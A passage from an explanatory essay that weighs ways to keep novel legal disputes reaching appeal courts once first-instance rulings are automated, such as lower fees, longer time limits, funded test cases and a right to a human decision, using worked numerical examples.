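| Funded test cases | Willingness, in chosen disputes | Mostly novel appeals, but the funder chooses the questions |
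| Right to a human decision | The number of automated rulings | More rulings from a stage where people may appeal more often |

The best evidence is for lowering fees. Claims by individual workers more than doubled in the year after Britain's employment tribunal fees ended. If abolishing a fee had a similar effect on appeals, the appeal rate would rise from 2% to 4%, and the court would receive 200 novel disputes instead of 100. It would also receive about 10,000 more appeals in total, nearly all of them routine.

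Time limits on appeals matter because people tend to notice novel questions slowly. Suppose 50 tenants a year lose over the same clause. With a one-month limit, a charity that notices the problem will find about four tenants who can still appeal. With a one-year limit, it will find 50, and at least one of them is much more likely to turn down a settlement from the landlord and continue the appeal. However, a longer limit also makes winners wait longer before they can rely on the result.

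Fresh review of the kind that Schlegel discusses would mainly attract ordinary disputes. Appellate courts already decide legal questions afresh, so the tenant's chance of winning on the cleaning clause would stay the same, while her chance of winning an argument about whether the flat was dirty would improve. If appeals in ordinary disputes doubled as a result, the court would receive 19,800 of them instead of 9,900, along with the same 100 novel ones. Some tenants who appealed about the facts would also raise an overlooked legal question, but the judges would have to read more to find it. The case for fresh review is that it would correct more errors, which is a good reason to adopt it even if it does little to develop the law.

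Funded test cases are the most economical way to bring novel disputes before judges. The court in the example receives 50 fewer novel disputes than its original 150. A government that tried to close that gap by encouraging everyone equally to appeal would have to raise the overall appeal rate from 2% to 3%, adding 5,000 appeals. A fund that could recognise novel disputes would need to pay for only 50. At 3,000 euros each, that would cost 150,000 euros a year, plus the cost of finding them. But whoever ran the fund would decide which questions the judges heard, and a fund that depended on the government might avoid questions the government did not want raised.

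A right to a human decision would instead move some disputes out of the automated stage. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects, but national law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards.

Suppose that people who chose a human judge appealed 15% of their novel disputes, as before, and that everyone else appealed 2%. The court would be back to 150 novel appeals if about 8% of people chose a human judge. Human judges would then make about 38,500 first-instance rulings a year, compared with 100,000 before the software arrived, so most of the savings would remain. This assumes novel disputes were as common among people who chose a human judge as among everyone else. They might be more common if people with unusual problems were the least willing to trust a machine.

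If people could ask for a human decision only after the software had ruled against them, that decision would be an extra stage before the appeal. Britain's disability benefit has such a stage, and 65% of the people who ask an official to reconsider do not go on to appeal.

People may also choose an automated ruling even when they could have a human judge. Lat, who proposed a pilot with appeals to a human, was contesting a traffic ticket at the time, more on principle than for the money. He wrote that he would have taken an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" if the court had offered one.
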